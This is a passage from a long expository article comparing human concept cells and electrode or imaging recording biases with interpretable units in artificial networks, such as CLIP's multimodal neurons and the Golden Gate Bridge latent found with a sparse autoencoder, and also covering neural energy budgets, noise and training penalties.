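A neuron can also respond to a second picture without having a second meaning. Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2021), in *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations*, studied 61 concept neurons while patients compared pictures. Of these, 33 fired during other pictures only when the task required a comparison with the neuron's preferred concept. The neurons were probably responding to the patient's thought of that concept, so someone who recorded only which picture was on the screen would count too many meanings.

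These findings conflict less than the labels "sparse" and "distributed" suggest. A cell can respond strongly to one picture in 100 and still vary slightly with many others, and which of these a study reports depends on how it defines a response. The recordings support the view that some cells are strongly selective and a smaller number are invariant, within a population that carries broader information.

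### Multimodal neurons in CLIP

In 2021, Gabriel Goh and colleagues at OpenAI described the best-known artificial counterpart to concept cells in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*. They studied CLIP, a model trained to match images with their captions, and explicitly compared its neurons with concept cells. One neuron in the part of CLIP that processes images responded to Spider-Man in costume and in drawings, to photographs of spiders and to pictures of the word "spider".

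This is an actual neuron in the network, and its invariance across photographs, drawings and written words resembles that of the Halle Berry cell. It is less selective, because it responds to both spiders and a superhero, which are different concepts connected mainly by a name. Training on captions would encourage a model to associate things that share a word. Another neuron responded to Donald Trump and more weakly to close associates such as Mike Pence, much as the Oprah Winfrey cell responded weakly to Whoopi Goldberg.

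### The Golden Gate Bridge latent

The Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet is a direction in activation space that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, they trained SAEs of different sizes on the residual stream in the middle of the model, and this feature comes from the largest. It probably has no single-neuron counterpart, since 82 percent of a sample of features from a smaller SAE had no neuron in any earlier layer whose activity correlated with theirs above 0.3.

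An interpretability researcher can collect examples from a unit's whole range of activity, unlike someone recording from a patient. For the bridge latent, the strongest activations were essentially all references to the bridge, while weaker ones included other bridges, monuments and San Francisco landmarks. Templeton and colleagues use "specificity" to mean that the concept should be present when the latent is active. They had another model, Claude 3 Opus, rate about 1,000 examples for each of four latents on a scale from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). Examples with strong activations scored high, and those with weak activations scored lower. The researchers had picked these four latents because they were easy to interpret, so the scores do not describe a typical latent.

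The weaker matches may occur because the latent responds in a graded way to related things, as a cell with a semantic tuning curve would, or because activation strength reflects the model's confidence. They could also come from interference between overlapping features or from SAE errors, in which case they have no meaning worth interpreting.

The latent is highly invariant across media and languages. It responded to images of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. When the researchers gave the model the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in languages including Chinese, Russian and Greek, this latent had the highest average activation. When they held the latent at ten times its maximum value, the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. This intervention, which has no counterpart in the recordings of concept cells, shows that the latent's direction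 can influence the model's output, though at a strength that never occurs in normal use.

### Latents that miss their own concept

A latent can be highly specific to a concept and still be inactive on many examples of it. Sensitivity is the share of relevant inputs on which a unit is active. If a latent is active on 10 of 100 passages about a bridge and on nothing else, every activation fits the label "bridge", but its sensitivity is only 10%. The Aniston unit also had imperfect sensitivity, since it did not respond to pictures of Aniston with Brad Pitt.

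Sensitivity is harder to measure than specificity because someone has to decide which inputs are relevant. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured sensitivity without writing a description of each latent. They gave a language model 15 passages that activated the latent, asked it to write ten similar ones, and counted how many of those also activated the latent.

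They applied this to an SAE with about a million latents, trained on the small open model Gemma 2 2B. Among 1,347 latents that an automated test rated as highly interpretable, 82 (6 percent) responded to no more than half of the new passages, and 23 (2 percent) to no more than a fifth. A clear label therefore does not guarantee coverage, although most latents scored well.

To check whether the new passages were similar enough to the originals, annotators compared 62 passages that had failed to activate a latent with passages that had activated it, without knowing which kind they were judging. They rated 79 percent of the failures as indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83 percent for passages that did activate the latent. Most of the failures were therefore due to the latents rather than to poorly matched passages.

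Average sensitivity fell as dictionaries grew, from between 0.92 and 0.94 for SAEs with 65,000 latents to between 0.85 and 0.87 for those with a million. One likely cause is absorption, in which a latent for mathematics does not activate on a passage about algebra because a more specific algebra latent activates instead. The true averages could be quite different, because Tian and colleagues had to exclude rare latents and those that needed more context than a short passage provides. This removed 79 percent of the latents in the million-latent SAEs, and a latent for a single bridge might well be rare enough to be excluded.

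### What the artificial units share with concept cells

| Unit | Selectivity | Invariance across formats | Only unit for its concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept cell | Strong among about 100 pictures, probably weaker across all concepts | Yes, by definition, but many selective cells lack it | Almost certainly not |
| Spider-Man neuron in CLIP | Partial, since ordinary spiders also drive it | Photographs, drawings and written words | Not established |
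| Golden Gate Bridge latent | Strong at high activations, weaker at low ones | Several languages and images | Depends on the dictionary |

Invariance is the property that both artificial cases clearly share with concept cells. The evidence for selectivity is better for the bridge latent than for any concept cell, because the researchers could sample the latent's activations from a very large body of text. However, that evidence is about a direction in activation space, and the model's neurons are still just as polysemantic.

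Uniqueness barely applies to a latent, because the division into latents depends on the dictionary, as it did for base64. In a smaller dictionary for the same model, one latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge, the Eiffel Tower and the Sistine Chapel. The number of cells that respond to Jennifer Aniston does not depend on an analyst's choices in this way, although estimates of it do.

The explanation for concept cells applies less well to artificial networks than the observation does. *Concept Cells and the Neural Bases of Human Memory* (Arruda and Quian Quiroga, 2026) describes these cells as building blocks of episodic memory, the memory of particular events, and distinguishes them from the more distributed representations that support general knowledge in the neocortex. CLIP learned to match images with captions, and Claude learned mainly to predict text. Representing a subject in the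 same way across formats helps with both tasks, so similar invariance can arise in a network without anything like a hippocampus.

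## Silent neurons, recording limits and full access to a network

Every estimate of how selective the brain's neurons are comes from the neurons researchers have managed to record. An electrode misses most of the cells around it, especially the quiet ones, and its signal can make two cells look like one. Researchers who study an artificial network avoid these problems because they can read every activation, but they still have to choose which inputs to give the network and how to interpret the responses.

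### From a spike to a recorded unit

An extracellular electrode sits in the fluid between cells, where a nearby spike causes a brief change in voltage. Rey, Pedreira and Quian Quiroga (2015), in *Past, present and future of spike sorting techniques*, describe how researchers turn this signal into a list of spikes for each neuron. A filter first removes slow fluctuations, typically keeping frequencies between 300 and 3,000 Hz. Software then marks each moment when the voltage crosses a threshold, usually set at three to five times the noise level, which it estimates as

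σ = median(|x|) / 0.6745

where x is the filtered voltage. The ordinary standard deviation would be a worse choice, because large spikes from one busy neuron would inflate it, raise the threshold and hide smaller spikes.

The next step is spike sorting, which assigns each spike to a neuron by the shape of its waveform. Spikes from different cells differ because the cells have different forms and lie at different distances and angles from the electrode. Sorting software summarises each waveform with a few numbers and groups similar waveforms into clusters. A well-separated cluster counts as a unit, and waveforms too small to separate go into a shared "multiunit" cluster.

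The first limit on the number of units is distance from the electrode. A spike's height falls roughly with the square of that distance, and only cells within about 50 μm produce spikes that form their own cluster. Spikes from cells up to about 140 μm away still rise above the noise but end up in the multiunit cluster, and those from farther away only add to the noise (Pedreira, Martinez et al., 2012, *How many neurons can we see with current spike sorting algorithms?*).

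Rey and colleagues expect about a hundred neurons within 50 μm of an electrode, yet researchers usually report fewer than ten. Damage from inserting the electrode and neurons that hardly fire may each account for part of the difference. Crowding also contributes. Pedreira and colleagues calculate that, at the cell density of the rat hippocampus, more than 30 neurons would produce spikes between 60 and 70 microvolts high, so researchers could not tell them apart by height alone.

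To find out how many neurons are missed because of spike sorting itself, the researchers simulated 95 ten-minute recordings, each containing between 2 and 20 neurons. Three experts sorted the recordings without knowing the answers. They found nearly all the neurons when there were few, but the number they found levelled off at eight to ten, even when there were 20. In simulations with many neurons, they missed about 80 percent of the neurons that fired less than once every two seconds and about 50 percent of those that fired more often. A different sorting program gave very similar results.

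Most of these errors came from putting two or more neurons into one cluster. In one simulation with six neurons, an expert grouped three of them as a single unit, although the same method separated those three correctly when no other neurons were present. The scoring was also lenient. A neuron counted as found if a cluster contained at least half of the neuron's spikes and at least half of the cluster's spikes came from that neuron, so up to half the spikes in a "correct" unit could come from neighbouring neurons.

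These figures are for single electrodes and 2012 software. Rey and colleagues note that a tetrode, which is four neighbouring electrodes, can isolate up to a couple of dozen neurons, because two cells whose spikes look alike at one electrode may look different at another. But the simulations contained no overlapping spikes, which are among the hardest problems in real recordings.

### How much of the cortex is silent

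Researchers used to add a further bias by choosing where to record. *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking* (Levenstein and Okun, 2022) describes how experimenters pushed a metal electrode slowly through the cortex until they found a cell that was firing vigorously. If hundreds of neurons are within reach of the tip at any time, the need to search suggests that vigorously firing cells are uncommon. In 2006, Shy Shoham, Daniel O'Connor and Ronen Segev suggested that over 90 percent of cortical neurons might be silent, and compared these neurons to dark matter.

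Researchers can test this by holding a glass pipette against a single cell, which lets them choose the cell before knowing whether it fires. O'Connor and others later used this method to record 106 neurons in the mouse's barrel cortex, which processes touch from the whiskers. Only 14 of them (13 percent) fired less than once every 100 seconds. From these data, Levenstein and Okun estimate that in a column of mouse sensory cortex, about 15 percent of neurons are silent by this definition, another 25 percent fire up to once per second, and 25 percent fire more than ten times per second.

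They conclude that dark matter is not a real problem, because most of the missing neurons do fire, but too rarely for a sorting program to isolate them. A neuron that fires once every 100 seconds leaves about six spikes in a ten-minute recording, which is hardly enough to form a cluster. The number of spikes that researchers can't assign to a neuron is roughly 20 to 50 percent of the number they can, enough to account for all the missing neurons if each fires slowly.

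This evidence suggests that the 90 percent figure is much too high for mouse sensory cortex, but it comes from only 106 cells in one area, so it doesn't show whether the figure is wrong for the rest of the brain. Whether a cell is silent also depends on the experiment. A concept cell may stay silent throughout a session if its preferred person never appears on the screen.

Researchers insert modern silicon probes without searching for active cells, which reduces the bias but does not remove it. In probe recordings from mouse visual cortex, the slower half of the neurons produced 8.7 percent of all spikes. In the pipette recordings, the slower half produced only 4.1 percent, which suggests the probes still missed many slow neurons. The two sets of recordings came from different areas and behaviours, so the comparison is approximate.

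### The same stimuli with two instruments

Calcium imaging avoids some of these losses. The neurons produce a protein that glows when calcium enters them, which happens when they spike. A microscope can detect this glow and can also reveal cells that never fire. But imaging measures calcium instead of spikes. If both methods were unbiased, they should agree on how neurons respond to the same stimuli.

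Siegle, Ledochowitsch and colleagues (2021), in *Reconciling functional differences in populations of neurons recorded with two-photon imaging*, tested this by comparing 11,030 neurons they had recorded with Neuropixels (silicon probes with hundreds of recording sites) and 41,578 neurons they had imaged. The two sets came from the same five visual areas in different mice. All the mice saw the same moving stripes, still stripes, photographs and film clips, on nearly identical equipment. The analysis covered only neurons that were probably excitatory.

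The two methods agreed on preferences, such as which speed or direction of stripes drove a neuron most. They disagreed on responsiveness, meaning whether a neuron reacted reliably to a type of stimulus at all. For every type of stimulus and in every area, the probes gave a higher proportion of responsive neurons. They also disagreed on selectivity, which was higher in the imaging data. The main measure of selectivity was lifetime sparseness,

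S = (1 − (mean of r)² / mean of r²) / (1 − 1/n)

where r is the neuron's response to each of n stimuli. S is 0 if the neuron responds equally to all of them and 1 if it responds to only one.

Siegle and colleagues first ruled out several simple explanations for the gap. Matching the cortical layers that the neurons came from made little difference, and neither did matching how much the mice ran. The imaged mice carried added genes for the glowing protein, so the researchers also made probe recordings in mice with those genes and found that the genes did not explain the gap either.

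They then converted the recorded spikes into simulated calcium signals and analysed them the same way as the real ones. This reduced the gap in selectivity for moving stripes from 0.41 to 0.14, on a scale where 0 means identical distributions and 1 means no overlap. The gap shrank because calcium signals exaggerate bursts and nearly hide isolated spikes. Suppose a neuron fires a burst of four spikes for one stimulus and two isolated spikes for another. Its spike counts of 4 and 2 give a lifetime sparseness of 0.2. If the calcium signal grows with the square of the number of spikes in a burst, the responses become 16 and 2, and the lifetime sparseness rises to 0.75.

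Unexpectedly, the conversion had almost no effect on responsiveness. Only 8 percent of neurons switched between responsive and unresponsive to moving stripes, with roughly equal numbers switching each way. The gap in responsiveness therefore seems to come from which neurons the probes pick up. Removing the least active 61 to 93 percent of imaged neurons brought the two methods closest on responsiveness but widened the gap in selectivity, because the most active imaged neurons were also the most selective.

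Of the filters Siegle and colleagues tried, only a strict limit on contamination, meaning spikes from neighbouring cells, improved the match with the imaging data for both responsiveness and selectivity. A neuron cannot fire again for a couple of milliseconds after a spike, so two spikes closer together than that must come from different cells. The match was best on both measures when they kept only units with no such pairs.

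| Adjustment | Gap in responsiveness | Gap in selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| Match layers or running | Little change | Little change |
| Convert spikes to simulated calcium signals | Little change | Much smaller |
| Keep only the most active imaged neurons | Smaller | Larger |
| Keep only the cleanest probe units | Smaller | Smaller, but not closed |

Nothing fully closed the gap in selectivity. The probe data may still have been contaminated in ways the test could not detect, since spikes from two cells don't always fall close together. Calcium levels might also carry information about the stimulus that spikes do not.

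The imaging results also depended on the software settings used to separate real events from other small rises in the signal. For one neuron, a measure of orientation selectivity fell from 0.91 to 0.45 when the researchers used a more permissive program. A suitable cutoff for small events could make the imaging data match the probe data on either measure, but no single cutoff worked for both, so adjusting the imaging software does not fully solve the problem.

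### Effects on estimates of sparsity and mixed selectivity

Losing quiet neurons makes a population look less sparse than it is. Let aᵢ be the share of stimuli that drive neuron i, and let pᵢ be the probability of recording that neuron. The expected average over the recorded neurons is approximately

Σ pᵢaᵢ / Σ pᵢ = (mean of a) + cov(p, a) / (mean of p)

The average share of stimuli that recorded neurons respond to is too high an estimate for the whole population whenever neurons that respond to more stimuli are also easier to record. Suppose 10 percent of neurons respond to 20 percent of stimuli, and the other 90 percent respond to 1 percent. The true average is 2.9 percent. If researchers record half of the first group and a fifth of the second, as in Pedreira and colleagues' crowded simulations, they get an average of 5.1 percent.

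The same bias inflates the share of mixed neurons if neurons driven by several variables fire more often overall. If 20 percent of neurons are mixed, and researchers record half of these but only a fifth of the pure ones, mixed neurons will make up 38 percent of their sample.

A spike-sorting program can make pure neurons, which each respond to only one variable, look like a mixed cell by merging their spikes. Suppose one neuron fires 5 spikes per second when variable a is 0 and 15 when it is 1, while its neighbour fires 2 when b is 0 and 10 when it is 1. If the program merges them into one unit, that unit will fire 7, 17, 15 or 25 spikes per second, depending on a and b, and will look like a linear mixed cell. If a unit combines three pure neurons, each equally likely to follow a or b, it will look mixed three times out of four.

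Merging is a particular problem in the human hippocampus because, as Rey and colleagues note, neighbouring cells there respond to unrelated concepts. A merged unit would therefore look like a polysemantic neuron, which makes the few concept cells with two known meanings hard to interpret. Separating the spikes of neighbouring cells in the human medial temporal lobe improved the decoding of pictures by 10 percent on average, and by up to 50 percent in some sessions.

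Merging cannot easily explain *nonlinear* mixing, though. Adding a response that depends only on a to one that depends only on b never produces a term in ab. In the example above, the effect of a is 10 spikes per second whether b is 0 or 1. Overlapping spikes that go uncounted could reduce the response when both neurons fire strongly, but this reduction should be small at moderate firing rates. The objection therefore applies less to the nonlinear mixing that Rigotti and colleagues reported in monkeys than it would to a count of linear mixed cells.

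Calcium imaging, by contrast, can make a cell that mixes variables linearly appear to mix them nonlinearly. For example, a linear mixed cell might fire bursts of 1, 2, 2 and 3 spikes for the four combinations of a and b. If the calcium signal grows with the square of the number of spikes, the measured responses are 1, 4, 4 and 9, so a adds 3 when b is 0 but 5 when b is 1. Researchers who want to count nonlinear cells in imaging data should first check how much of the apparent interaction could come from the calcium signal.

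Merging neurons of two pure types into one unit also blurs the categories, because the unit has an intermediate response profile. Posani and colleagues used electrode data when they found that most areas of mouse cortex lack clear categories of neurons, so contamination might explain part of their finding. Contamination would have to be widespread to explain most of it.

Siegle and colleagues' results show that the recording method can change how specialised neurons appear to be. They sorted neurons by which of four types of visual stimulus each one responded to reliably. About 10 percent of neurons responded to all four types in the imaging data, compared with about 40 percent in the probe data. Neurons that responded to none of the types were the largest class in the imaging data, but the probe data contained no such neurons. The two sets of results became similar when the criterion for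 the probe data was raised from responses on 25 percent of trials to 40 percent.

### Complete access to a microprocessor

None of these losses affects an artificial network. A researcher can list every neuron, including those that never respond, and read each activation separately from its neighbours'. For example, Bricken and colleagues could count the latents that never fired, but nobody can count the silent neurons around an electrode. Researchers can also set any activation to any value, rerun the same input and then restore the original network exactly. They might hope that complete access would be enough to explain how a system works.

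Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tested this hope on a simulation of a chip that engineers already understand, the MOS 6502, which was used in the Apple I and early Atari games. The simulation gave the state of each of the chip's 3,510 transistors, which act as switches, at every moment. Jonas and Kording treated three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as the chip's behaviours. A good explanation would describe how the chip fetches an instruction, decodes it, and uses parts such as registers and adders to carry it out.

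They first disabled each transistor in turn by forcing it to stay on, and checked whether each game still drew its first picture. Disabling any of 1,560 transistors stopped all three games, while disabling any of another 1,565 had no effect. Disabling any of a further 186 stopped only one game. These 186 transistors perform simple operations that aren't specific to that game, although by the reasoning behind many lesion studies they would count as transistors for Donkey Kong or Space Invaders.

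Other methods gave equally misleading results. Some transistors appeared strongly tuned to the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen, although they had no direct role in setting it. A clustering method applied to the wiring produced several types of transistor, but the chip has only one physical type. When the researchers reduced the activity of the whole chip to six components, some closely followed the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. These signals are real, but finding them does little to explain how the chip processes information.

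The chip also shows how a component with one function can seem to have many meanings. A transistor in an adder helps compute scores, positions and anything else that requires addition. It would look polysemantic to a researcher who described it by the situations in which it is active. "Part of an adder" is a better description, but the researcher would need to know what the circuit computes to arrive at it, and could not read it directly from a list of inputs.

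Critics of the study object that a brain is too different from a chip. In Science News' *What Donkey Kong can tell us about how to study the brain*, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski called the comparison "provocative, but misleading". A brain is highly redundant and varies in how it responds to the same situation, while a processor is designed to respond identically every time. This is a fair objection to using the lesion results to predict how a brain would behave. Removing one neuron from cortex rarely has a noticeable effect, whereas for 44 percent of the chip's transistors, disabling just one stopped every game.

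But variability and redundancy mostly make a system harder to study, so they don't explain why the methods failed on the simpler one. Jonas and Kording acknowledge the differences and argue that most should have made the chip easier to analyse. The experiment has a more serious limitation, which is that it used a fixed set of methods without a theory to guide them. The three games involve many operations at once, and the simulations covered only the start of each game. Jonas and Kording accept that they could have searched for adders if they had known the chip contained them, and that lesions would have been more informative if they could have made the chip repeat a single operation. The study therefore shows that complete data and standard analyses are not enough, but it doesn't rule out understanding the chip through experiments.

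Artificial networks seem to fit this conclusion. Jonas and Kording noted in 2017 that complex networks were still opaque even though people had built them. Researchers have since traced some specific behaviours, such as how a language model works out the capital of the state containing Dallas, but they needed targeted questions and interventions as well as access to the activations.

### What an intervention disturbs

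Interventions in brains are less precise than they appear. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, discuss experiments on zebra finches. Suddenly silencing one song area disrupted the birds' singing at once, but after permanent damage to the same area, the birds soon recovered. They explain that sudden silencing also disturbs the circuits that depend on the area's normal input. A short-term experiment can therefore make an area seem more necessary than it is. Recovery doesn't prove that the area was unnecessary, because other areas can sometimes take over a lost function.

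In an artificial network, a researcher can change one unit without physically touching any other, but later layers still respond to the change. When researchers remove attention heads from a language model, later components can partly compensate, by an amount that varies with the input. This compensation makes the removed heads look less important than they are. It resembles the finches' recovery more than their sudden loss of song, except that it happens within a single run and without further learning.

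Researchers can learn more from several interventions together than from a single one. In a 2016 experiment that Hu and colleagues describe, mice had to remember a planned movement during a short delay. When researchers briefly silenced a motor area on one side of the brain, activity there soon returned to its previous pattern. When they silenced the area on both sides, the activity did not recover before the delay ended. Either side could apparently maintain the plan and restore it in the other, which silencing one side alone would not have shown.

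Even a successful intervention may not reveal what a component does. In *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024) cite studies of where GPT models store facts. Some researchers found that certain middle layers carried factual information, but editing those layers did not reliably change the facts as expected. The layers mattered, but researchers had probably misunderstood what the layers did.

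### Choices that bias studies of networks

With full access to a network, researchers don't have to sample neurons, but they still have to sample inputs. Vilas and colleagues argue that even work that starts from the smallest parts of a network depends on assumptions about which components to study, which conditions to change and which behaviours to measure. People or other models also have to interpret the results. These choices can produce errors like those in electrode recordings.

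Looking only at the inputs that activate a neuron most is similar to searching the cortex for cells that fire vigorously. A neuron might have an activation of about 10 for Korean text and about 3 for academic citations. If a dataset has 1,000 Korean tokens and 50,000 citation tokens, the top 20 examples will all be Korean, and the neuron will look like a Korean detector, even though 98 percent of the tokens that activate it come from citations. Sampling from the whole range of activations, as Bricken and colleagues did, avoids this mistake.

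Researchers can also miss one of a neuron's meanings completely if the dataset has no examples of it, just as they can miss what a concept cell responds to in a session of a hundred pictures. A dataset for studying a language model can be millions of times larger and still leave out a language or subject.

The conclusion can also depend on which layer a researcher examines. Someone who examined only the InceptionV1 layer with the car detector might conclude that the network has a dedicated neuron for cars, while someone who examined only the next layer might conclude that it doesn't.

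Other researchers can correct these mistakes by running the same network on Korean text, examining the next layer or repeating an intervention with a different replacement value. In a brain recording, a neuroscientist cannot recover a neuron that the electrode never isolated. Limits on recording are therefore a poor explanation for polysemantic neurons in a network, although the experimenters' choices can change how many of them appear to exist.

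### Wiring diagrams with matched recordings

Connectomics, which maps the connections between neurons, gives neuroscientists part of this access, but a wiring diagram alone has well-known limits. Jonas and Kording had every connection in the chip, which made the simulation possible, but they could not work out the chip's organisation from those connections with standard methods. A brain's diagram is harder to use because there are many types of neuron and the diagram does not fully specify how each neuron turns its inputs into spikes. Vilas and colleagues add that neural circuits seldom match the steps of a mental process one-to-one.

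Newer projects combine the wiring diagram with recordings from the same tissue. Calcium imaging is well suited to this because, as Siegle and colleagues note, researchers can find the same neuron again under an electron microscope. It is very difficult to locate the source of a spike recorded by an electrode precisely enough to do that. The MICrONS project, which published its main results in 2025, imaged about 75,000 neurons in a mouse's visual cortex while the animal watched videos. It then reconstructed about a cubic millimetre of the same tissue, with roughly half a billion synapses.

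Researchers can use data of this kind to answer some questions that recordings alone leave open. The reconstruction includes neurons that never fired, so researchers can count all the cells in a piece of cortex instead of estimating how many an electrode missed. They can also check whether cells with different tuning send their output to different targets, which would help test whether keeping the number of connections low favours cells with a single meaning.

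But the recordings still have the biases of calcium imaging, and they cover only the stimuli the mouse saw. A neuron that stayed silent during the videos will have a position and connections in the diagram, but its tuning will remain unknown. The size of a synapse gives only a rough idea of its strength, and nobody can rerun this mouse's cortex with one connection changed. In an artificial network, researchers know every weight exactly and can rerun the network with any one of them changed.

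## Energy cost, noise and training objectives

Complete access to a network shows how its neurons behave, but not why training made them behave that way. Neuroscientists often explain the brain's codes by two pressures: spikes use energy, and neurons are unreliable. These pressures can shape artificial networks only if training includes something like them.

### The energy cost of a spike

A spike lets ions flow into the cell that fires and into the cells it signals to, and pumps then use energy to move the ions back out. Attwell and Laughlin (2001), in *An energy budget for signaling in the grey matter of the brain*, estimated these costs for the rat. Assuming an average firing rate of four spikes per second, they attributed the largest share of the energy to the spikes themselves. They predicted that a brain could save energy by spreading each signal over many neurons and keeping no more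 than 15 percent of them active at once.

In *The Cost of Cortical Computation*, Lennie (2003) scaled the energy budget up to human cortex, where neurons are larger and have more synapses. Each spike there uses about 2.4 billion molecules of ATP, the molecule that supplies energy inside cells, or 3.3 times as much as in a rat. After subtracting other energy uses from the cortex's measured consumption, Lennie found enough left for an average of only 0.16 spikes per neuron per second. If a strong signal is ten spikes in 200 milliseconds, about 1 neuron in 312 can send one at any moment, even if all the others are silent. Even when Lennie deliberately chose several assumptions to allow more spikes, the average rose to only 0.94 per second.

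Both budgets assumed that each spike lets in four times the minimum amount of sodium, a figure from the squid giant axon. Later measurements in mammalian cortex gave 1.24 times the minimum, and Howarth, Gleeson and Attwell (2012) recalculated the shares for rat cortex in *Updated energy budgets for neural computation in the neocortex and cerebellum*.

| Use of signalling energy | 2001 budget | 2012 budget |
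|---|---|---|
| Spikes | 47% | 21% |
| Receptors on the receiving cells | 34% | 50% |
| Resting potentials | 13% | 20% |
| Transmitter release and recycling | 6% | 9% |

The revision changes where the energy goes more than the limit on activity. Applying the same correction to Lennie's figures reduces the energy used by a human spike by about a quarter and raises the sustainable average firing rate only from 0.16 to about 0.22 spikes per second. Synapses use most of the remaining energy, so a spike that reaches many cells uses more than one that reaches few. The budgets may still change, since *Cerebral blood flow and energy demand* reports evidence that they underestimate the energy needed to recycle the vesicles that hold transmitter.

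### The best share of active neurons

If spikes are expensive, a brain could save energy by keeping most neurons silent, but neurons that never fire carry no information. Levy and Baxter (1996), in *Energy Efficient Neural Codes*, looked for the best compromise. Suppose that each neuron is either active or inactive, and is active with probability p, independently of the others. It can then carry at most

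H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits. If an inactive neuron costs 1 unit of energy and an active one costs r units, the average cost is 1 − p + rp. The most efficient code maximises the ratio H(p)/(1 − p + rp), and setting the derivative to zero gives the condition

p = (1 − p)ʳ

When r is 1, a silent neuron uses as much energy as an active one, so the best code is the one with the greatest capacity, in which half the neurons are active. As r grows, the best code has a smaller fraction of neurons active.

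| Cost of activity, r | Best fraction active | Bits per neuron | Bits per unit of energy | Bits per unit of energy with half active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 16.5% | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| 100 | 3.3% | 0.21 | 0.049 | 0.020 |

The saving requires extra neurons. With r = 100, a code with half its neurons active can carry 100 bits with 100 neurons, using 5,050 units of energy. The most efficient code needs about 474 neurons to carry the same information, but uses about 2,040 units. Pressure to save energy therefore favours having more neurons than the information needs, which is the opposite of superposition.

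Lennie estimated that firing ten spikes in 200 milliseconds takes more than 100 times as much energy as staying at rest, which makes the best fraction of active neurons about 3 percent. Laughlin and Sejnowski (2003), in *Communication in Neuronal Networks*, give a range of 1 to 16 percent across several estimates of this energy ratio. On Lennie's energy budget, if 3 percent of neurons in a working area are firing strongly, only about a tenth of the cortex can be working at once. Lennie therefore thinks the brain needs a way to allocate energy between areas, such as attention.

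The ratio r also differs between cell types, so no single fraction is best for the whole brain. Howarth and colleagues estimate that granule cells in the cerebellum use 71 percent of their signalling energy on resting potentials and 10 percent on spikes, while Purkinje cells use 9 percent and 52 percent respectively.

For an artificial network on ordinary hardware, r is close to 1, because a standard layer performs the same multiplications whether an activation is 0 or 10. Most of the energy goes to moving numbers around. *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs* cites an estimate that fetching two numbers from memory takes roughly 64,000 times as much energy as adding them. This energy use doesn't directly influence what the neurons represent, because the training loss doesn't include it.

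### Sparse activity does not require sparse features

Pressure to save energy favors sparse activity, in which few neurons are active at once. Superposition causes little interference when few features are present at once, which depends on the inputs rather than on how the network encodes them.

Neuron activity can be sparse even when features are dense. For example, if ten features are each present half the time, a network with 1,024 neurons, one for each combination of features, would have only one neuron active at a time. The triangle of three features in two neurons shows the reverse, since its features are sparse but its activity is dense.

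Sparse activity also does not give each neuron one meaning. Suppose that in a network of 1,000 neurons, a random set of 33 neurons represents each of 10,000 items. When one item is present at a time, 3.3 percent of neurons are active, which is the best fraction for r = 100, but each neuron responds to about 330 items. In the extreme case, Bricken and colleagues' networks had only one active neuron at a time and still had polysemantic neurons.

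An energy cost may not even discourage two rare features from sharing a neuron. If f₁ and f₂ are never negative and a neuron responds to their sum, its average squared activity is

E[(f₁ + f₂)²] = E[f₁²] + E[f₂²] + 2E[f₁f₂]

The first two terms give the energy two separate neurons would use, so sharing a neuron takes extra energy only when the features occur together. If each feature has value 1 on 1 percent of inputs, independently of the other, average energy use is 0.0202 for the shared neuron and 0.0200 for the two separate neurons combined. Sharing itself therefore adds very little, though other neurons must still indicate which feature is present, and they use energy too.

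Feature sparsity also reduces the errors that arise when features share dimensions, provided the readout is nonlinear. Shi and colleagues discuss two features stored in one dimension. As the features become sparser, a ReLU readout recovers almost all the variance of both, whereas every linear readout leaves at least half of it unexplained. This benefit doesn't depend on a penalty for activity, so a network can learn superposition even when training doesn't reward saving energy.

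### Unreliable neurons

Noise favours redundancy in biological codes. Laughlin and Sejnowski note that cortical synapses fail to release transmitter for 50 to 90 percent of incoming spikes. A neuron's signal-to-noise ratio grows only with the square root of its number of ion channels, so doubling the ratio takes four times as many channels and four times the energy. They therefore argue that an efficient brain should divide information among many noisy neurons instead of sending it through a few precise ones. Synaptic release failures also save energy, halving the consumption of grey matter by one estimate.

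Averaging removes noise quickly only if the noise differs from neuron to neuron. If each of N neurons has noise with variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is

σ² [1/N + ρ(1 − 1/N)]

Averaging 100 neurons with independent noise reduces the standard deviation to 10 percent of a single neuron's. If the noise has a correlation of 0.1 between neurons, the standard deviation falls only to 33 percent, and averaging a million neurons lowers it only to 32 percent. But a readout can cancel shared noise when the neurons have different tuning, as the earlier example of neurons A and B showed. The noise that limits a population's accuracy is the part that changes its activity in the same way a change in the stimulus would.

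A trained artificial network runs with almost none of the noise found in biological neurons. Computers round numbers, so adding them in a different order can change the last digits. In bfloat16, a common low-precision format, rounding changes a number by at most about 0.4 percent, whereas the spike count of a visual cortex cell that averages nine spikes has a standard deviation of 33 percent of its mean. A language model may choose its next token at random, but only after its layers have computed the probabilities, so the choice adds no noise to the activations that produced them.

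Interference can affect a later neuron as noise would, but the same input always produces the same interference, so averaging over repetitions of the input won't remove it.

### Costs that training does include

Some parts of ordinary training resemble biological constraints, but most do not limit activity as an energy budget does.

| Part of training | What it acts on | Nearest biological counterpart | Does rotating the axes change it? |
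|---|---|---|---|
| Weight decay | Squared weights | Cost of strong synapses | No |
| Dropout | Randomly chosen activations, during training only | Synapses that fail | Yes |
| Squared activation penalty | Activity | Energy, if strong firing is disproportionately costly | No |
| Absolute activation penalty | Activity | Energy, if each spike costs the same | Yes |
| ReLU | Negative activity | Firing rates that cannot fall below zero | Yes |

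Weight decay, which steadily shrinks a network's weights, is the most common of these penalties, and it can increase activity. If a neuron's outgoing weights halve, its activity has to double to have the same effect on the next layer. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) rely on this trade-off in their simulations in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*. They penalise weights partly because a network penalised only for activity can make its activity tiny and its outgoing weights enormous.

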